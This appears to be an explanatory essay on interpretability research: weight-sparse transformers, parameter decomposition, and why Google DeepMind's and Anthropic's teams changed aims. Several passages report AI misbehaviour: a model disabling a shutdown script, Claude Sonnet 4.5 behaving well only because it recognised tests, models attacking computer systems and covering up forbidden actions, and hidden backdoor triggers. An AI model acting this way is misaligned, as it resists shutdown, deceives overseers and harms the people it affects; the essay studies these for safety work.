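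The readers are more clearly progress when they help researchers decide where to look. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used it and answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions from one reader, the natural language autoencoder, quickly suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, a slower method that traces causes, then showed that the model did draw more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

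This division of labour saves human time, but it limits the search to what a reader can put into words. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it, and a reader made from a copy of that model might miss it too.

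## Can a network be trained or divided into simpler parts?

Tools such as the J-lens can suggest where to look in a model, but someone still has to work out the mechanism, and in ordinary models the explanation tends to be long. Some researchers have tried to shorten it by changing what they explain. OpenAI trained language models to have few connections. Another group, now at Goodfire, splits the weights of an already trained model, rather than its activations, into simple pieces.

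A short explanation of OpenAI's models could just mean that those models are simpler than ordinary ones. Splitting a model's weights does not change the model, so a shorter explanation from that method would mean that some of the earlier complexity came from the tools.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed nearly all of these connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

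The models learned from Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and pruned the model to a circuit for each one:

1. Give an on/off switch to every neuron, every channel of an attention head (one number in its queries, keys or values), and every point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
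2. Freeze each switched-off part at its average value over the training text.
3. Train the switches to keep both the errors and the number of active parts low, then take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%.

The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers froze a circuit's parts and left the rest of the model running, the model did very badly on the task.

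For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. This is encouraging, because most methods in this field get harder to use as models grow. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

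Sparse weights also remove interference weights, the meaningless connections that overlapping features create and that dictionaries leave behind. Leo Gao points out in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that making weights sparse is a straightforward way to be sure a model has none. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can each be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

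### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes, the parts with switches, and nine connections. It works in three steps:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects a mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Where the string might end, an attention head in a later layer looks for the first neuron's signal among the earlier tokens, so it attends mainly to the opening mark.
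3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Suppose the first signal raises the head's attention score for the opening mark from 0 to 5, and nine other tokens have a score of 0. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the attention. If the second signal is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head copies 0.94 or −0.94, respectively.

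This account doesn't rely on labels such as "name mover" that hide further computation. However, the two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

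A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Among 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two.

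The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the sparse model add an extra closing bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. These successful predictions are more convincing than the circuit's small size because they concern the whole model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

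But the bracket circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

### Pruning can find circuits the model doesn't use

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that they didn't match what the full model was doing.

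Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task in which the next word should be "when" after a clause about a woman and "is" after one about a man. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit was larger, but there was no reason for the model to contain one at all, so pruning seems to have built it from parts that do other things.

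Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can predict "him" from Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Drori pruned the model on sentences like this, then tested the circuits on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on these, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, because pruning had removed the model's method of using the first person's gender and left the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second person's.

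Drori set the removed parts to zero because that gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may be more faithful. Drori also stresses that the results show a fault in the pruning, not in sparse training. The 16-fold difference might remain with a better pruning method, since the researchers pruned both kinds of model in the same way, but this isn't certain.

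### Bridges to ordinary models

Even if researchers perfectly understood a sparse model, they couldn't conclude that ordinary models contain the same circuits, because training with a strict limit on connections might lead to a different solution.

To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation and also rewards matching the ordinary model's predictions in mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

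The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the signal for the type of quotation mark to the value it has for a single mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

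This shows that the bridge found a direction in the ordinary model that affects the right behaviour, but not that the ordinary model computes that direction in the same way as the sparse one. Bridge training also pushes the sparse model to resemble the ordinary one wherever it can. The long-list mistake is independent evidence of a shared method, because the ordinary models that made it had no bridges. Both kinds of evidence so far come from very simple tasks.

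The other obstacle is that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Better software would help, but AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train a leading model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 to learn which circuits to look for, or bridging a large model only on an important topic such as deception. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

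### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition studies the ordinary model directly. It assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input, so it should be possible to write the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter at a time. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted the components to add up to the original weights, as few as possible to be active on each input, and each to be simple, involving few layers and few independent directions.

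The method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, kept a fixed number of them, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It worked only on toy models. Every component was as large as the whole network, the gradient estimates could be poor, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components each input needed.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, start with much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix W and has a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. It measures how far the incoming activation points along v, then outputs that amount of u. A small network predicts each piece's importance g on the current input, from 0 to 1, and the piece then runs at a random strength m between g and 1. Leaving out a further term that tests one layer at a time, the training loss is:

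L = ‖W − Σ uvᵀ‖² + β₁ × (change in the network's output) + β₂ Σ gᵖ

The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The second requires the output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces run at random strengths, and the third pushes as many importance values as possible towards zero.

Random strengths expose pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Switching both off changes nothing, so a cruder method would classify both as unnecessary. But if the first runs at 80% strength and the second at 30%, the score changes by 2.5, so both have to count as important in training.

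### What it finds when the answer is known

The method does well on the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed it up to 20 pieces. It used five, one for each feature, and left the other 15 near zero. It also recovered 40 features stored in 10 dimensions.

To test for splitting, they added a matrix that passes the first network's two numbers on unchanged in the middle of that network. A dictionary trained on this step could keep adding narrower latents, but the new method used exactly two pieces, the fewest that can make up the matrix. The older method failed this test.

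A third toy network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The older method found about 100 separate parts in the weights leading out of the neurons, while the newer one found 50 pieces that always work together as a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues think the newer result is right, and it fits the network's weights more closely. But they were unsure what the answer should be before they ran the method, so this test is weaker evidence than the others.

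Absorption is harder to rule out, because the training loss can reward it. Take the earlier example of perpendicular directions w₁ for "starts with S" and w₂ for "short", with a matrix that passes both on unchanged. The obvious division has one piece that reads and writes w₁ and another that reads and writes w₂, so the word "short" needs both. But the same matrix is also the sum of a piece that reads w₁ − w₂ and writes w₁, and a piece that reads w₂ and writes w₁ + w₂. On "short", the first piece outputs zero, so the word needs only the second. With the word frequencies used earlier, the average number of pieces needed falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and no choice of random strengths reveals an error.

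The general piece then misses some cases it should cover, as the general latent in an SAE does. This calculation covers only a single matrix, and the later layers of a real network might make absorption less likely. The published experiments test for splitting rather than absorption, so it's unclear how often absorption happens.

### A whole language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to a toy transformer with an induction head and to parts of GPT-2. It also warns that when researchers decompose only a small part of a model, training can add computation to the unused pieces that the original model never performed.

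Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They made two main changes to the method. Besides choosing the pieces' strengths at random, they searched for the combination of strengths that damaged the output most. They also penalised pieces that are needed often, because some pieces had been doing two unrelated jobs, one for positive inputs and one for negative.

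The model had about 10,000 working pieces and needed an average of 205 of them at each token. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number that fired at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of working latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. This is some of the best evidence that splitting comes from the tool, although so far it covers only small models.

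The pieces can also span several attention heads. One pair, active on nearly every token, makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. A researcher who examined that layer's heads one by one would describe the same behaviour several times.

How much of the model the pieces explain depends on what happens to the rest:

| Pieces that run | Loss | Equivalent share of the model's training |
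|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to the one for GPT-4 with a dictionary at a single layer, but this one covers every layer of a far smaller model.

The supposedly unimportant pieces aren't always harmless either. A search for damaging combinations of them noticeably changed the model's predictions within 20 steps, and by 160 steps the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to such searches, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts the model hardly uses, but they think the method should do better.

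A case study shows how much the choice of test matters. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with 55% probability. A neat graph of the 14 pieces that seem necessary makes the right prediction on its own, but it fails completely when a search can switch the other pieces partly back on. A graph that still works under such a search is far more intricate, and the one for the same prediction two tokens earlier has 162 pieces.

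The researchers then removed the first graph's layer 1 attention outputs from the real model, and the probability of the bracket fell from 55% to 1.5%. Under the simpler test, removing the same outputs from the graph left the probability at almost 100%. In *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they say this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. The result fits what Drori found in sparse models, so some of the simplicity in published circuits may come from how researchers test them.

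### Editing and larger models

If the pieces are real parts of the model, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on 10 examples had more side effects on general text than the edit did. The researchers had picked a task that suited their method.

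Someone else has already reused the published pieces in a hackathon project, *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*. Fine-tuning worked better when it was restricted to the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

The method still doesn't fully explain a computation. Its graphs show which pieces influence which others, but not how their outputs combine inside the neurons, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from a graph alone. In a May 2026 forum post, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also released as audio, the researchers nevertheless called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

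In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a different version of parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model about 120 times larger, with around 8 billion parameters. They tie each piece of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, which narrows down the possible ways to divide the weights. They also train the pieces to reproduce what happens at that matrix instead of the whole model's output.

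That makes the method much easier to scale, and the researchers used it to recover mechanisms from the circuit that chooses between John and Mary. But a good match at one matrix doesn't guarantee that the model's final answer would stay the same if every matrix were treated this way. Relying on activation features may also bring back some of the problems with dictionaries.

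## Why have leading teams changed their aims?

Researchers who train sparse models or divide up weights still hope to explain whole networks, but two of the field's best-known teams no longer treat that as their main goal. These teams know the evidence as well as anyone, but they gave several other reasons for the change, so their decisions don't necessarily show that full understanding is out of reach.

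### A forecast of reliable diagnosis

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a checkup for models, similar to an MRI scan, that would probably reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or give in to attempts to get around its safeguards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet strongly that such checkups would be reliable within five to ten years, even for very advanced AI. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027.

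Amodei made this forecast while believing that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that models contain millions of circuits, of which people had found only a few by hand. Labelling a billion concepts at one minute each would take one person, working full time, more than 8,000 years. His forecast therefore depends on machines doing most of the work, or on a checkup not needing the whole list, much as a doctor can find a tumour without describing every cell.

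He also worried that interpretability would arrive late. He thought AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, several years before the date he gave for reliable checkups.

### Can an explanation be short enough?

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the project has contradictory goals, because researchers want an account of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model that does the same.

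Training can find a large network for a task that has a short description. For example, a short formula describes almost everything that the network for modular addition does. But most of what a language model knows is more like the facts about balloons than like addition, and those facts may have no short description.

A better reply is that the complete explanation can be enormous as long as the answer to each question is short, because nobody needs the whole explanation at once. Programmers fix faults in operating systems whose source code no one person has read in full, because they can find the relevant part. If each of Amodei's billion concepts had a ten-word label, the labels would fill about 60 gigabytes, which a computer could search even though no person could read it all.

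That works well for finding out why a model gave a particular answer, but less well for establishing that a model will never do something, because the exception might be in a part nobody has looked at. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the related point that a summary keeps the general patterns and loses the exceptions, which are often where the risks are. This objection seems harder to answer than the comparison between terabytes and a paragraph.

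They also think the field has produced almost no useful results in more than a decade. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying the parts that seemed to carry out one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers the general criticism unfair. He points out, for example, that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That is a real result, but it came from understanding one mechanism, so it's weak evidence that anyone can understand a whole model.

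Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, answered this kind of objection in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that many cancer treatments depend on knowing how cells work, even though cells are tiny compared with bodies. He also said that a model sometimes has a single direction for quite an abstract idea, whereas no single atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain. He doesn't think anyone can tell in advance which level of analysis will be most useful.

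### Google DeepMind turns to practical tasks

Nanda himself had once hoped to understand models fully, partly because he had seen how neatly the modular addition network worked. But in the interview, recorded in July 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the idea "hasn't really panned out". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

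The often-quoted line that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" comes from Wiblin's summary of the interview. The reason he gives is that the barriers are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. Nanda's own claim was narrower. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because too much will remain unexplained. He doesn't expect any other method to provide that guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

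On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its guiding goal. It now works on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, and its researchers check their progress on a "proxy task", a measurable test on today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that shows whether they have learned anything.

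The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers wouldn't want) on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted the activations on a prompt about talking to a real user from those on a prompt about being tested, then removed the resulting direction from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this pair of prompts. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been no use here.

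In another example, the team investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

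Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could pass a test and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The direction removed from Sonnet might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so removing it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doesn't think this happened, but a fuller account of the mechanism would settle the question.

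The team's own work on SAEs had also pushed it towards practical tests. For the first half of 2024, it tried to improve how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with few active latents. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a better score meant or how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team then tested what SAEs could do, which led to the negative results described in an earlier section. It now thinks that attempts at full understanding should be tested in the same way.

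Some readers thought this would discourage important science. One argued in the comments on the announcement that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Google DeepMind accepts that this might be true and says that its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It claims only that the field already has plenty of such research, so an additional researcher will probably do more good on a practical task.

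### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks claims that the ambitious project has failed are greatly exaggerated, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests.

He compares OpenAI's circuits with the earlier one that chooses between the names John and Mary. That circuit's 26 attention heads have 1,664 channels between them, while the newer circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour he considers roughly as complex. OpenAI's test was also harder, because the averages that replaced the switched-off parts lacked the information about sentence type that was present in the John and Mary study's averages.

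Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one. Drori later found that pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use, which weakens the claim about faithfulness more than the claim about size.

Gao has two main reasons for wanting full understanding. The first is that some questions are very hard to settle from the outside, such as whether a model is well behaved or only pretending to be. He compares outside tests to debugging a program by making it print messages. The programmer learns a little from each message but can keep a wrong assumption for a long time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

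The second reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. For example, the one pair of prompts that worked on Sonnet 4.5 may also work on the next model, but nobody has an explanation that would let them predict this.

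Gao also argues that full understanding is a specific enough goal to measure. Researchers can already think of measures so strict that every existing method scores zero, so they use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter. He sees the zero scores as plenty of room for progress, but they also show how far away the goal is, and he accepts that full understanding may be impossible. He hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018, would teach researchers enough to build an interpretable GPT-2.

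*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, takes a position between them. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data, but argues that each side misses something.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious project. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the team's work as laying a foundation for the field, mainly by trying to solve the problem of superposition. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the old agenda as fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. The team now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately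 or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction and continues some basic science.

The first reasons Lindsey gives are about need and urgency. One is that reading what a model writes may stop being a good way to catch problems, because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

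Another reason is that models have misbehaved, and someone has to explain why. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation led it to act that way. Interpretability is well suited to these questions, and investigators can't wait for a complete list of features to answer them.

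These reasons don't include a finding that full decomposition is impossible. The interest in other levels of abstraction might reflect some disappointment with the lowest one, but a team can start studying another level without concluding that the lowest is hopeless. The change also brings the team closer in one respect to Amodei's forecast, which was about diagnosing problems and didn't require explaining the whole model.

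The two teams have moved in a similar direction for partly opposite reasons. Google DeepMind was impressed by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. Anthropic's team expects to learn less that way in future, so it thinks looking inside is becoming more necessary.

### What a change of aims is evidence of

A team can drop a goal because it's impossible, because it would take too long, or because something else has become more valuable. To illustrate the third reason, suppose full understanding would be worth 100 and has a 5% chance of success, while a monitoring project would be worth 10 and has a 40% chance. The expected values are 5 and 4, so the team pursues full understanding. Then deployed models start to misbehave, and monitoring becomes worth 15. Its expected value rises to 6, so the team should switch, even though it thinks full understanding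 is as likely as before.

Anthropic's stated reasons mostly fit this pattern, so its decision is weak evidence about how complex models are. Google DeepMind's is stronger, because its team says it was disappointed by progress and lists specific obstacles. These don't all point to the same kind of difficulty, though:

| Obstacle Google DeepMind lists | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Models now write long reasoning, use tools and act over many turns | There is more behaviour to explain, whatever the tool |
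| Superposition, especially across layers | The network itself is complex, if superposition is as common as the team assumed |
| Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing | Partly a fault of dictionaries, partly features they haven't found |
| Self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret | The tests are unreliable |
| Models built to be interpretable are too expensive at the largest sizes | The method costs too much |

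Only the first two reasons are mainly about the complexity of what researchers are trying to explain, and the second has since been disputed. The team also writes that it can't rule out its earlier approach succeeding with more time, and that the best argument for its new approach is that it seems useful.

The team's general picture of networks is less hopeful. It thinks they have some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks nearly all the field's successes come from the readable part. This is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about edge cases, but the team says its decision didn't depend on this picture. The two groups also draw different conclusions from it. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to receive fewer resources, while Nanda warns against scaling it down drastically.

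The two teams' decisions also aren't independent. Google DeepMind built its case around work by Lindsey's team, and Lindsey commented on a draft. Two laboratories that read each other's work and face the same rapid progress in models could easily make the same choice for the same reasons, so the second decision adds less evidence than one from an unconnected team would.

People can also agree on the evidence and still choose different aims. Gao and Nanda both think that full understanding is far away, that nobody has shown it to be impossible, and that researchers need measurable tests. Gao wants to keep pursuing full understanding because the benefit would be so large, while Nanda prefers a smaller benefit that he is more likely to get.

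A team can move away from an aim even as findings become more encouraging. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote that the outlook for understanding networks might be far better than he had feared, and a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme soon supported part of his case about neurons. Weeks later, Anthropic's team announced its move away from full decomposition.
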